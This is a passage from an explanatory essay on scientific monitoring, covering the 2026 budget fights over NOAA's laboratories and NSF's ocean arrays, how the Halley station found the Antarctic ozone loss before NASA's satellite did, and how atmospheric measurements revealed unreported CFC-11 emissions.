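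Political discomfort with the results is an easy explanation to overuse, because it fits only some of the funding crises. It fits 1981 well, when the new energy secretary was saying there was no real global warming problem, but not 1963, when few politicians had heard of the problem. It also doesn't fit 2013, when ordinary budget pressure and NSF's withdrawal nearly ended the carbon dioxide record under Barack Obama, who wanted action on climate change. The American Institute of Physics places that crisis under George W. Bush, but Obama was president that year.

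### The fight over NOAA's laboratories

Both budget pressure and politics are plainly involved in the current dispute. The Trump administration proposed abolishing NOAA's Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research for fiscal year 2026, and again for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The office includes the Global Monitoring Laboratory, which maintains NOAA's carbon dioxide record. The administration's stated aims were to simplify management, "align research closer to operations" and concentrate on public safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Some programmes would move to the weather and ocean services, while climate research, laboratories and joint institutes with universities would lose their funding.

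NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, defended the plan at a House hearing in April 2026. He said NOAA would move much of its internal research to the operational offices and that the cuts would fall mainly on outside research. But Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* reported that the proposal would eliminate funding for the global monitoring network, including Mauna Loa, and for 14 other climate laboratories. Closing Mauna Loa would also hurt the Scripps record, which depends on that observatory.

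Scott Franklin, the Florida Republican who chaired the hearing, made a broader case for the request. In his opening statement, he said Congress should ask whether every programme helps NOAA protect lives and property. He also argued that NOAA could often buy good data from companies for less than it would cost to collect the data itself.

Buying data works only if a company can make money collecting it. Many businesses need weather data, but the market for greenhouse gas measurements has been much weaker. In 2011 the monitoring company Earth Networks announced a network of 100 greenhouse gas stations, in partnership with Scripps. Two years later 25 were running, and the company's president said the network had no significant customers. The government could create a market by promising to buy the data for decades, but the company's record would then depend on annual budgets, as NOAA's does.

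Congress has so far refused to close the research office. The 2026 budget moved some of the office's programmes to the weather service but kept the office's funding. President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

But an approved budget did not guarantee uninterrupted work. In April a pause in federal grant funding led to furloughs at the Global Monitoring Laboratory, and staff returned only after the government released the money on the 16th. NOAA's staffing has also fallen, from more than 12,200 full-time posts in its main accounts in 2024 to just over 11,000 in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

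For 2027, the House committee's bill would give the research office 2% less than in 2026 and direct NOAA not to close or merge its laboratories. It would provide nearly $6.5 billion for NOAA's main accounts, while the administration requested nearly $5.0 billion. The Senate's draft, released in November, would also keep the office, with funding for most of its programmes flat or slightly higher (Gerard 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists a total of $6.2 billion for NOAA.

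Neither bill was law when the Senate draft appeared. Congress had passed a stopgap on 1 September to fund the government through 11 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

### The ocean instruments

On 21 May 2026 NSF set out to remove most of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $368 million network that has recorded ocean temperature, chemistry and currents since 2016. NSF planned to take all the equipment out of the water at the Irminger Sea, Station Papa, Endurance and Pioneer arrays, leaving one cabled array in operation, according to the Initiative's *Announcement on NSF OOI Descoping* (2026). NSF did not wait for Congress, which had not agreed to the funding cuts the administration had twice proposed.

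NSF's spokesman, Michael England, said the agency wanted "a nimbler approach" to changing scientific priorities and new technologies, and was managing the life cycle of its research facilities. Eos' *Trump Administration to Remove Hundreds of Deep Ocean Observation Instruments* also reports the objections of Hilary Palevsky, a marine biogeochemist who had used the data for a decade. She feared researchers would lose both a site for detecting long-term change and the hard-won skill of keeping instruments running in such places. Crews had already started removing instruments from the Endurance Array, off Oregon and Washington, just as forecasters expected a strong El Niño and an ocean heatwave there.

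NSF's original plan covered about 900 buoys and sensors, according to Vergano (2026) in *Trump administration reverses course on plan to dismantle ocean monitoring network*. Scientists and senators from both parties protested, and NSF reversed its decision four weeks after announcing it. In its *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative*, dated 18 June, NSF promised to keep operating the remaining arrays. The Endurance Array was already out of the water, and NSF said it planned to put the equipment back after servicing. That would restart the record, but nobody can recover the measurements missed in the meantime.

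The network's long-term future is unsettled. On 27 August, NSF's *Request for Input on Future Ocean Observing Priorities* asked the public which observations the agency should maintain, whether it needs fixed sites or movable instruments, and how to measure the value of observations over time. NSF had also promised to convene an expert panel.

### The case against measuring just in case

NSF's wish for flexibility resembles an argument that ecologists have made about their own field. Nichols and Williams based their criticism of open-ended monitoring on a 1964 paper by the biophysicist John Platt, who thought that science advances fastest when researchers look for results that rule out some of the rival explanations. Nichols and Williams concluded that monitoring should always be part of either management or research.

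In management, the measurements help people make decisions, such as what hunting limit to set this year, and in research they help scientists choose between rival models. A survey that does neither may show that a bird is declining but not why, so scientists must then do another study to learn how to help it.

The money also has other uses. Bennett and colleagues (2018) accept that long-term monitoring has revealed important environmental threats, but they warn that it takes money and time that may be scarce, and that people sometimes monitor instead of managing. Even in a well-designed programme, results may come too late. McDonald-Madden and colleagues (2010), in *Monitoring does not always count*, advise conservationists who plan to learn as they go to check whether the species and the funding will last until there are results.

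The Mauna Loa record would have done badly on the management test, because for years no government decision depended on it. It would have done better as research, because Revelle and Suess wanted to learn how quickly seawater takes up carbon dioxide, and Keeling could compare the observed rise with human emissions. Continued funding after 1960 would have been harder to justify, since Keeling had already found the rise. A sceptical official could reasonably have called the experiment complete, although it took a longer record to show that only about half of the emissions were staying in the air.

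Other ecologists have taken a middle position. In *Who needs environmental monitoring?* (2007), Gary Lovett and colleagues agreed that some programmes waste money, and recommended designing them around clear questions, keeping the data accurate and accessible, and giving good programmes steadier funding. In 2009 David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens proposed "adaptive monitoring", in which researchers revise their questions and methods as they learn, without breaking the continuity of the main record. Keeling's programme did something similar, adding sites and carbon isotope measurements while continuing the original series.

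### How much to spend on surprises

Wintle and colleagues used a model to compare the returns on targeted and open-ended monitoring. They concluded that paying for open-ended monitoring may be defensible, but only if it is more likely than a targeted design to discover or confirm something previously unknown. The expected benefit of such a discovery, including any costs it avoids, must also be substantially higher than the benefit of a well-planned targeted programme.

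A much simpler calculation shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose a fixed budget can pay for either programme. Let *p* be the chance that the open-ended programme catches an important surprise, and *q* the chance that the targeted one does. Let *S* be the value of catching the surprise, and *T* the value of the better decisions that the targeted programme would reliably produce. If the open-ended programme has no other use, it is the better purchase when

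(*p* − *q*) × *S* > *T*

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 5%, *q* is 1% and *T* is $2 million. Catching the surprise must then be worth more than $50 million to justify the monitoring. If *p* is only 1.4%, it must be worth more than $500 million.

Nobody knows the true values of *p*, *q* or *S* for a surprise that has not happened yet, so governments cannot use a formula of this kind to calculate how much to spend. They can use it to see how optimistic a programme's supporters must be to justify the spending, and the supporters can then defend or abandon those assumptions. Wintle and colleagues similarly recommend that planners state their objectives, costs and expected benefits openly.

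Most funders don have to choose only one kind of monitoring, so they can apply the same comparison to the next $100,000 instead of the whole budget. The first few open-ended measurements will often add the most, because later ones increasingly record the same events. In that case the best plan is to reserve a modest share of the budget for open-ended measurements and spend the rest on known questions. The right share will vary, but a poorly designed survey isn't worth funding. For example, if a bird survey is too small to detect the loss of half the population, *p* is close to zero, however valuable an early warning would be.

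### When each side is right

Nichols and Williams are right when a manager has a decision to make now, the money could pay for action, and the proposed survey would produce only a noisy trend. They are also right to distrust success stories. People remember Mauna Loa because it found something important, and they rarely write histories of records that were kept for 30 years and changed nothing. A fair estimate of the benefits of monitoring has to include those records.

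Open-ended monitoring is easiest to defend when the measurement is cheap and precise, when many causes would affect it, and when nobody can go back and collect a missed year of data. The carbon dioxide record meets all of these conditions. Even if Scripps had spent $700,000 in each of the 68 years since 1958, the total would be under $50 million, not counting the cost of the observatory. The Tasmanian spotlight counts were far less precise, but they were simple to make, and no later study could have replaced them.

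The Ocean Observatories Initiative is harder to justify because it cost far more. A few scientifically interesting surprises might not be worth $368 million, so its supporters also have to point to regular uses, as the senators did when they cited coastal safety. Perhaps only some of the arrays meet that standard. The questions NSF asked in August 2026 are a sensible way to find out, but crews had already taken the Endurance Array out of the water.

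## Why was the Antarctic ozone loss reported by a ground station before the satellites?

In the early 1980s the British Antarctic Survey considered saving money by ending the ozone measurements at Halley, its research station on a floating ice shelf at 76° south. Ozone levels there did not seem to be changing. The measurements continued, and in May 1985 three of the survey's scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, used them to report that Halley had lost about a third of its springtime ozone. NASA had been measuring Antarctic ozone from a single satellite since 1978, so people asked why NASA had not reported the loss first.

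NASA's software kept the low satellite readings and marked them as doubtful, though it is popularly believed to have thrown them away. Staff noticed the marks almost a year before the British paper came out, but they held back mainly because data from the ground station they used as a check incorrectly showed normal ozone.

### The loss that scientists expected

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans and refrigerators. They are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Scientists expected the loss to appear first at an altitude of about 40 km, where ozone naturally varies little, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018). Both men worked on NASA's satellite ozone data at the time. So little ozone lies at that altitude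 that scientists expected the total amount overhead, averaged over the globe, to fall by only about 1% a decade. For a layer of 300 Dobson units, that is 3 units in ten years. Nobody expected to distinguish such a small change from natural variation and instrument drift for a decade or more.

The US National Academy of Sciences made a similar forecast in 1982. It suggested a global ozone loss of 5–9% over 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate, according to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*.

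These forecasts influenced where and when people looked. A small trend is easiest to see where the noise is lowest, and Farman had found that Antarctic ozone varied least from day to day in the southern autumn. October, in the southern spring, was much noisier. Autumn was therefore a good time to look for a loss of 3 units, but anyone watching only then would miss a loss of 100 units that happened only in spring. Shanklin recalled in an interview (Norton 1999, *Jon Shanklin*) that he and his colleagues had expected to wait 50 or 100 years for anything significant to appear in their data.

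### The instrument at Halley

The staff at Halley had measured ozone since the International Geophysical Year with a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument that compares the brightness of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one of them strongly and the other weakly, so the more ozone there is overhead, the fainter the first looks beside the second. Leaving aside the light that air and dust scatter, the relation is

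log(*I*₁/*I*₂) = *C* − (*a*₁ − *a*₂) × *m* × *X*

Here *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the brightnesses of the two wavelengths at the ground, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the known strengths with which ozone absorbs them. *X* is the amount of ozone overhead, and *m* is the length of the sunlight's slanting path relative to a vertical one. *C* is the value the left-hand side would have above the atmosphere. Observers usually repeat the measurement with a second pair of wavelengths and subtract one result from the other, which removes most of the effect of scattering and of any instrument fault that affects both pairs equally.

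Observers can also use this equation to calibrate the instrument on site. As the Sun climbs on a clear day, *m* changes while *X* stays nearly constant, so the readings fall on a straight line. Extending that line to *m* = 0 gives *C*. The British relied on this method because sending a Dobson away for comparison with the world standard would have stopped observations for about two years, and the voyage might have changed the instrument anyway. Shanklin told Norton that he trusted the early calibrations only to within about 10%, which was precise enough to detect a loss of 30% but far too imprecise to detect a loss of 1% a decade.

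Halley's location also helped. The station lies inside the winter polar vortex, a ring of winds that isolates the cold air over Antarctica, and British Antarctic Survey's *Back to Basics* credits the discovery to this location and the length of the record. Observers at the South Pole have to wait longer for the Sun to rise high enough for measurements, and by then, Shanklin said, most of the ozone hole has gone. The same loss would have been much harder to detect at the Argentine Islands, the survey's station farther north, where ozone can change by half from one day to the next.

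### Ten years of readings on paper

When Shanklin joined the survey in 1977, part of his job was to check the ozone readings. There was a huge backlog because the observers had written everything on paper, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. The survey had processed the data from the 1960s but not from most of the 1970s.

Typists entered the numbers into a computer, and Shanklin wrote programs to calculate the ozone amounts. His programs also checked whether values fell within a range, much as NASA's did. But when a value looked wrong, he tried to find the particular mistake behind it. Typists misread ones as sevens. Observers wrote down the time on the kitchen clock instead of universal time, or read the dial in the wrong direction and turned 980 into 1020. Shanklin corrected a reading if one such mistake explained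 it, or if two did and he was certain of both. If he needed three, he deleted the reading. One person could do this only because a single station produces so few readings.

Shanklin found the first hint of a decline when the survey was planning an open day. He wanted to reassure visitors that neither spray cans nor exhaust from the supersonic airliner Concorde had harmed the ozone layer, so he compared recent readings with those from a decade or more earlier. The recent October values were lower. Farman was unimpressed because October values varied so much that one low year meant little, but the next October was low too.

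Shanklin has dated the open day both to the late 1970s and to 1983, so it is hard to say how long the suspicion lasted before anyone acted on it. His own account in the National Library of Scotland's *Back to the future* supports an early date, because he says he found the low values before his first trip to Antarctica in December 1981.

On that trip he took a new Dobson to Halley and ran it beside the old one for two weeks, and their readings agreed. The new instrument had been bought mainly so that the survey could bring its other Dobsons home in turn for overhaul, but the agreement also made it unlikely that a failing instrument had caused the low readings. The comparison also showed that the manufacturer's temperature correction for the new instrument, which had prisms made of a different kind of quartz, was wrong in the cold.

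A loss that appeared only in spring still might have come from something that happened to the instrument every spring. Shanklin and his colleagues considered several possibilities:

- Cold could have altered the readings, but the instrument stood in a heated hut, and monthly tests with a standard lamp showed no seasonal change.
- Dirt could have collected over the winter, but that should have caused a jump in the lamp readings.
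- A careless observer could have made errors, but the observers changed every two years and the decline continued.
- The instrument could have pointed slightly away from the Sun, but experiments in Antarctica showed that this mattered by only a few Dobson units.

By 2 November 1984 Shanklin had written a draft showing that October ozone had fallen systematically. Farman wanted to explain the loss before publishing it, while Gardiner pressed to publish quickly. Shanklin thought the backlog of unprocessed readings might have helped them notice the loss, because someone who processed each year's readings as they arrived would have had less reason to compare them with much older ones. The backlog also delayed them, since most of the decline came after 1976 and a team without a backlog could have had readings from several low Octobers by about 1980.

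### What the British team published

Average October ozone over Halley had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200, mostly since 1976, according to Bowman's (1986) summary of the 1985 paper. The expected global loss over the same period was about 3 units. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, describe the same data as a smooth, spring-only decline from about 1975 that left the 1980–84 values about 30% below the earlier ones.

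The 1985 *Nature* paper's figures showed October averages from 1957 to 1984 and February averages from 1958 to 1984, according to the captions in *How one Nature paper in 1985 led to the discovery of the ozone hole*. The February data served as a control, because a gradual loss of instrument accuracy should have affected both months. Only the October averages had dropped sharply.

The evidence about the cause was weaker. Shanklin and his co-authors plotted CFC concentrations upside down on the ozone graphs, so that the rising CFC levels tracked the falling ozone. He later admitted they had adjusted the scale to make the two match, and thought they probably shouldn't have. Almost any two quantities that change steadily can be made to match this way.

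The ozone loss had two serious rival explanations. Air with less ozone might have been rising from below, or the ozone might have been following the Sun's 11-year cycle of activity. Farman answered the first with weather records from the same years, which showed no shift in winds or temperatures. The Halley record made the second unlikely because it covered more than two solar cycles. NASA's satellite had been in orbit for only about half a cycle, so no one could have told a lasting decline from a solar effect using its data alone.

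Scientists confirmed chlorine's role in 1987, when NASA flew aircraft into the ozone hole. Clouds form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on the surface of the cloud particles convert chlorine into a form that destroys ozone when the Sun returns. Earlier forecasts failed to predict the hole because they left out these reactions.

### How NASA turned light into ozone readings

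The Nimbus-7 satellite carried two ozone instruments. The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) mapped the amount of ozone overhead across the globe, and a companion instrument also estimated how ozone varied with height. Both measured ultraviolet light that the Earth and its atmosphere scattered back to space. In outline, NASA processed the data like this:

1. The instrument recorded the brightness of the returning light at several wavelengths. More ozone meant less light at the wavelengths it absorbs.
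2. The software had to turn brightness into an amount of ozone. Many different arrangements of ozone could account for almost the same light, so it started from 21 standard profiles, which are typical distributions of ozone with height. Scientists had built them from balloon, rocket and ground measurements.
3. The total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The software used them to estimate how much ozone would account for the light it had recorded.
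4. If the estimate fell far outside that range, the software had no suitable profile and flagged the result as doubtful. At the low end it flagged anything below 180 units.

TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, or 137,000 a day, so some automatic check of this kind was unavoidable. If just 1% were faulty, staff would have had to examine 1,370 readings by hand every day. The limit of 180 Dobson units also seemed safely low, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone anywhere before 1983.

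But with a normal level of about 300 units, ozone could fall by 40% before the software flagged any readings. Halley's October average of about 200 was still above the limit. Between 1979 and 1982, the satellite should have been recording unusually low ozone with most of it unflagged, so the flags can't explain why nobody at NASA spotted the decline in those years, a puzzle that Norton raised with Shanklin.

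A better explanation is that the satellite team had little reason to trust a downward trend. Within a year of launch, contaminants had settled on the optical surfaces of both instruments. An international panel concluded that the instruments could no longer measure the small changes scientists expected, and NASA did not have a correction for total ozone until about 1983. Shanklin has also suggested that averaging ozone around whole circles of latitude would have hidden the hole, because it usually sits to one side of the pole. Bhartia told Hansen (*Discovering the ozone hole*, 2012) that there were hints of the hole in 1981 but nobody could see it clearly until 1983.

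### The sudden increase in flags

NASA's processing ran about nine months behind the satellite, so staff did not reach the readings for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. They then saw a sudden increase in flags for low ozone over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

Random errors could not have produced this cluster. If 1% of readings were wrong by chance, and independently of each other, the probability that at least seven out of ten neighbouring readings were wrong would be about one in a trillion. The cluster must have had a common cause, in either the instrument or the atmosphere. A fault in the instrument was an obvious possibility, since NASA had designed it to last one year and it had been running for five. But the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt points out in *What did NASA know? and when did they know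 it?* (2017) that it was giving normal readings over the rest of the world.

The team then compared the satellite's readings with those from an instrument on the ground. A data centre in Canada collected ozone readings from stations around the world and printed them in volumes called Redbooks. The team had long used the American station at the South Pole to check satellites, and it found the station's October 1983 readings in the Redbooks. The station had reported about 300 units, while the satellite had measured less than 180.

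The South Pole readings were wrong. Someone had set the station's Dobson to the wrong wavelengths, so the values of *a*₁ and *a*₂ in the calculation did not apply to the light it was measuring. In 1986, the station's scientists withdrew the readings from October to December 1983, calling them "erroneous and uncorrectable". By bad luck, the mistake had produced an ordinary value of 300. A range check can catch only errors that produce unusual values, so the false reading passed while the true value, below 180, was flagged.

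The team received the South Pole's readings for October 1984 directly from the station, and they matched the satellite data. In December it submitted an abstract on the low ozone of both years to a conference in Prague. The British paper appeared in May 1985, three months before the conference.

To draw its first maps, the team needed profiles for ozone amounts that nobody had recorded before. It extended the existing ones in a straight line. If *P*₂₀₀ and *P*₂₅₀ are the ozone amounts at a given height in the profiles for 200 and 250 units, the amount in a profile for *X* units is

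*P*ₓ = *P*₂₀₀ + (*X* − 200)/50 × (*P*₂₅₀ − *P*₂₀₀)

For 150 units, this gives twice *P*₂₀₀ minus *P*₂₅₀. Balloon measurements later showed that the real profiles had a different shape in the lower stratosphere, but the maps were roughly right. Bhartia presented one of the maps in Prague in August 1985. It showed that the loss extended across the continent, which a single station could not show.

The South Pole error delayed NASA by about five months. With correct readings, the team could have announced the low ozone in the summer of 1984, before Shanklin had written his draft. It would have had a dramatic map but weak evidence of a long-term decline. Bhartia and McPeters say that low values alone were not surprising, because satellites had recorded about 200 units over Antarctica as early as 1970. The surprise was that October ozone had kept falling for years, which Halley's record was much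 better suited to show.

### How the popular story spread

The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing that NASA had missed the ozone hole because its software used "robust" statistics, methods that reduce the influence of extreme values. Nobody could give him details, so he wrote to NASA. He published the reply from Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's ozone processing team, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). McPeters traced the story to a colleague who had given a wrong answer on the television programme *NOVA*. The colleague had not been working on ozone processing at the time.

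Schmidt, who had often repeated the story himself, now calls it "mostly true, but not quite", which seems fair. The software did set aside the most important readings, and until someone examined the flags, anyone who used only the unflagged data was no better off than if the software had deleted the rest. But the software kept the flagged readings, so the team could investigate in 1984 and later recalculate.

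Farman gave a more critical account in an interview for the British Library, which a reader excerpted in the comments under Schmidt's article. He said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was told. He complained that NASA would spend millions of dollars on a satellite but would not pay one person to look at the results, though he granted that "at least they didn't delete it".

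Farman and the NASA scientists disagree about who noticed, and the accounts also differ on smaller points:

| Question | Accounts |
|---|---|
| When did NASA process the October 1983 data? | June 1984 (Bhartia and McPeters), July (McPeters in IMS Bulletin) or August (Schmidt) |
| How many readings did the software flag? | About 70% for October (Farman); a sudden increase, with no percentage (McPeters) |
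| When did NASA staff know? | Within hours of processing the data (Bhartia and McPeters); around January 1985 (Farman) |
| How low had Antarctic ozone been before? | About 200 units since 1970 (Bhartia and McPeters); never below 220 before 1979 (NASA's definition of the ozone hole) |
| Could the team have checked other stations? | Only the South Pole's data were available (McPeters); Japanese readings in the Redbooks were low too (Shanklin, in Norton) |

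The documents favour NASA's account of when it knew about the low ozone. The conference abstract dates from December 1984, before the January date Farman remembered, and it was about the low ozone of 1983 and 1984. It does not prove that staff noticed within hours, a claim that rests on the memories of people with a reputation to defend. Farman did not work at NASA, and his 70% figure is a spoken recollection from decades later, though it could still be about right for the area around the pole. He was right that the software should have reported how much it was rejecting, whatever the exact figure was.

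The other disagreements may be partly about definitions. The 1970s satellite values near 200 units were rare, and nobody knew at the time whether they were real, so a baseline that used only trusted measurements could have left them out. Shanklin may also have been looking at Japanese data from different years than the data NASA needed in mid-1984.

### Warnings that led nowhere

NASA had an early clue that its method worked badly over Antarctica. In the winter of 1978, Thomas Kleespies, a young programmer, was reprocessing 1970–71 data from an older satellite instrument. He plotted where the software had failed to produce an acceptable ozone value. Kleespies (2015) recalls in *Discovering the ozone hole* that one of the eight types of failure was an ozone value below about 200 units, and that those failures were mostly over the Antarctic. Senior scientists interrupted his presentation to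 discuss the map for most of an hour, but reached no conclusion.

Kleespies now regards the map as an early sign of ozone destruction, but that is probably too strong, since Halley's ozone did not start falling steeply until about 1975. The failures could have come from naturally low ozone or from the difficulty of measuring with the Sun near the horizon. Still, the map did show that values from one region repeatedly fell outside the accepted range. If the team had asked for more balloon measurements there, it might have had low-ozone profiles years before it needed them.

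The next warning came from Shanklin, who wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island, Virginia, on 10 October 1983 to report values of about 200 units at Halley. He asked whether satellites could confirm them and whether the eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón might be responsible. A manager replied in November that he had passed the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone. But staff at Wallops measured ozone with balloons and rockets, while the satellite team worked at the Goddard centre in Maryland, and there is no record that the letter went any further.

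Even Goddard could not have answered the letter quickly, because it had not yet processed that spring's data. Staff there might also have found 200 units unremarkable. The letter would have become useful in mid-1984, when the team was looking for anything to confirm its low readings.

Shanklin has said that he also wrote to the Satellite Ozone Analysis Center but got no reply. He later called this fortunate, because an answer might have let NASA publish first. The center sent the British stations a list of times when satellites would pass overhead, and the observers made extra measurements at those times so that NASA could check its instruments. But in 1984, the people who most needed such a check were relying on measurements from the South Pole.

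The Goddard team could not look up the Halley data because the British had not sent them to the shared archive in Canada. In 1999 Shanklin told Norton that the survey still wanted to improve its data before depositing a final version, although by then it released provisional figures straight away. This is understandable, since later readings make a calibration more certain. But in 1984 even Halley readings with an error of 10% would have been enough to show that the satellite readings were right and the South Pole readings were wrong.

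Shigeru Chubachi also found unusually little ozone in the spring when he took measurements at Syowa, Japan's Antarctic station, from February 1982 to January 1983. He presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984 and published them in the proceedings, but few people noticed. According to Martin Heimann, another commenter under Schmidt's article, people at the conference told Chubachi to check his calibration. Shanklin thought that Chubachi could not have drawn a firm conclusion because Syowa's record was patchy. Chubachi could not have established a long-term decline, but his readings could still have prompted others to investigate.

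The South Pole station's records also contained evidence of a decline. Komhyr, Grass and Leonard (1986), in *Total ozone decrease at South Pole, Antarctica, 1964–1985*, found that ozone there had fallen by roughly 20% since the mid-1960s, with the largest decreases in October and November. They published this after the British paper had given researchers a reason to look for a decline.

### Rules for automated filtering

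Many automated filters, unlike the one at Mauna Loa, have to screen values for plausibility, and the ozone case suggests several rules for them.

The programme should publish the share of readings it rejects and the reason for each rejection. This would have addressed Farman's complaint, because a large rise in that share is informative even if every rejected reading is unreliable. Staff need separate figures for each region and season, because they could easily overlook a local rise in a worldwide figure. The mature ozone hole covers about 20 million square kilometres, or 4% of the Earth's surface. If the satellite's readings were spread evenly and the software rejected every one inside the hole for a month, it would reject an extra 4% of that month's readings and only 0.3% of the year's.

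It should also map where the rejections cluster and compare each map with those from earlier years, because some clusters are normal. Transmission errors should be scattered roughly at random, so a cluster means either that the method fails in that place or that something real is happening there. Both are worth investigating. Satellite readings are always noisier where the Sun is low, for example, so Antarctica would have had more than its share of rejections even without any ozone loss.

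Monitoring programs have to keep raw values, including those behind rejected results. The software had calculated ozone for the flagged readings without a suitable profile, so those ozone figures were unreliable, but the brightness measurements were still good. With better profiles, NASA could recalculate the ozone, and in 1986 its scientists published a corrected record that showed the decline year by year.

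Software should flag impossible readings separately from unprecedented ones. It can safely reject a negative amount of ozone, which is impossible. A reading of 170 units was possible, but lower than any that people trusted. McPeters defended the limit of 180 on the ground that nobody had reliably measured less, which is a good reason to check a lower reading but a poor reason to assume it is wrong. A third flag could mark results outside the range that the software's method can handle. Bhartia and McPeters say this is why the ozone readings were flagged, and such results call for a better method as well as a second look. The software should send unprecedented and out-of-range results to a named person once there are more than a set number of them.

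These flags would still miss a decline that stays within the accepted range, as Antarctic ozone did until 1983. To catch that, someone has to compare each October with earlier Octobers, as Shanklin did.

Finally, a surprising result should be checked against more than one reference. When the satellite and South Pole measurements disagreed, the team could tell that at least one was wrong but not which. A third measurement from Halley would probably have settled the matter. But extra references help only if they don't share a weakness. The two ozone instruments on Nimbus-7 both depended on the 21 standard profiles, so they could have agreed that ozone was below 180 units and both been wrong for the same reason.

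## How did outside measurements expose breaches that official reports had missed?

Outsiders found two breaches of pollution rules that regulators' own evidence had missed. In 1987, two years after the British paper on Antarctic ozone, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the gases that destroy the ozone layer. By 2010 they had reported the end of almost all CFC production, but outsiders found a breach by measuring the air at remote sites. Outsiders also found a breach of US limits on nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. US regulators had believed this pollution was dealt with because new cars had to pass one of the strictest emissions tests in the world.

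### Calculating emissions from the air

Manufacturers used CFC-11 in refrigeration equipment and to make insulating foam, and much of the gas is still inside that foam. Researchers call this stock the *bank*. It held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008 and leaks slowly, so some CFC-11 would reach the air for decades even if every factory obeyed the ban. Proving a breach therefore requires showing that more CFC-11 is escaping than the bank could leak, not just that the gas is in the air.

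Nobody can measure the leaks from every building and refrigerator, but researchers can calculate the total from the air. It is like watching a bath with the plug slightly open. If you know how fast the water drains and how fast the level is falling, you can work out how much the tap is adding. For CFC-11 the drain is the stratosphere, where the gas breaks down, and the calculation is

*E* = *B*/*τ* + Δ*B*

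*E* is a year's emissions, *B* is the amount in the atmosphere, and *τ* is the lifetime, the average time a molecule survives. Δ*B* is the change in *B* over the year, which is negative when *B* falls.

From 2002 to 2012 the air held an average of about 247 parts per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11, and the level fell by 2.1 ppt a year. Given a lifetime of 57.5 years for CFC-11, destruction alone would have lowered the level by 247/57.5, or 4.3 ppt a year, so emissions must have added the other 2.2 ppt a year. One ppt of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so emissions were roughly 53,000 tonnes a year. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues used a more detailed model that treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately, and got 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year.

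The lifetime is the least certain number in this calculation. It could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years, which in the simple version above gives emissions of 38,000 to 87,000 tonnes. But a wrong lifetime distorts every year's estimate in nearly the same way, so most of the error cancels when researchers compare one period with another, as a constant calibration error did in Keeling's record. The lifetime contributed only about ±1,500 tonnes to the uncertainty in the change the team reported.

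### A decline that slowed down

Stephen Montzka and his colleagues at NOAA had been measuring CFC-11 in the air at remote sites for more than two decades. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and forecasters expected the concentration to fall increasingly fast as less CFC-11 remained in existing foam and equipment to leak out. But it fell at a steady rate until 2012 and then more slowly, by only 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The team calculated that emissions had averaged 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, which was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25 ± 13%, above the 2002–2012 average.

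The amount of CFC-11 in the air kept falling throughout, Montzka told the Associated Press (2018). Watching only for a rise would have missed the breach. The team noticed it because ten years of steady decline had given them a baseline for the rate of fall as well as the level. Montzka called the result "the most surprising and unexpected observation I've made in my 27 years", according to Big Think's *Scientists shocked by massive emissions of a banned, ozone-destroying chemical*.

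The slowdown alone was weak evidence that anyone had broken the treaty, so the team first had to consider other explanations. Instrument drift was the easiest to rule out, because all three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the slowdown. One system took measurements at the sites, and two in Colorado analysed air from flasks. Staff maintained the reference gases for one of the flask systems separately, and estimated that its scale had stayed consistent to within 0.1 ppt from 2010 to 2017.

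Changes in air circulation were a more plausible explanation, because if less air passed between the stratosphere and the surface, the decline in CFC-11 at the surface would slow without any new emissions. However, other long-lived gases showed no comparable change, and the difference in CFC-11 between the hemispheres had grown by 50%. Most CFC-11 comes from the north and takes about a year to mix into the south, so a bigger difference suggests new emissions in the north. When the team simulated the atmosphere with the real winds and constant emissions, the difference did not grow.

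The simulations also showed that circulation might account for as much as half of the calculated increase. An increase of only 6,500 tonnes, with an error of ±5,000 tonnes, would have been hard to distinguish from zero using the slope alone, so the evidence from the two hemispheres was especially important. The team reexamined the question in 2021 and concluded that circulation had affected the 2014–2016 figures less than they first thought.

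Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was most likely making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Faster leaks from the bank, perhaps caused by the demolition of old buildings, would explain the rise only if the share escaping each year had doubled in 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories probably make only a little CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals.

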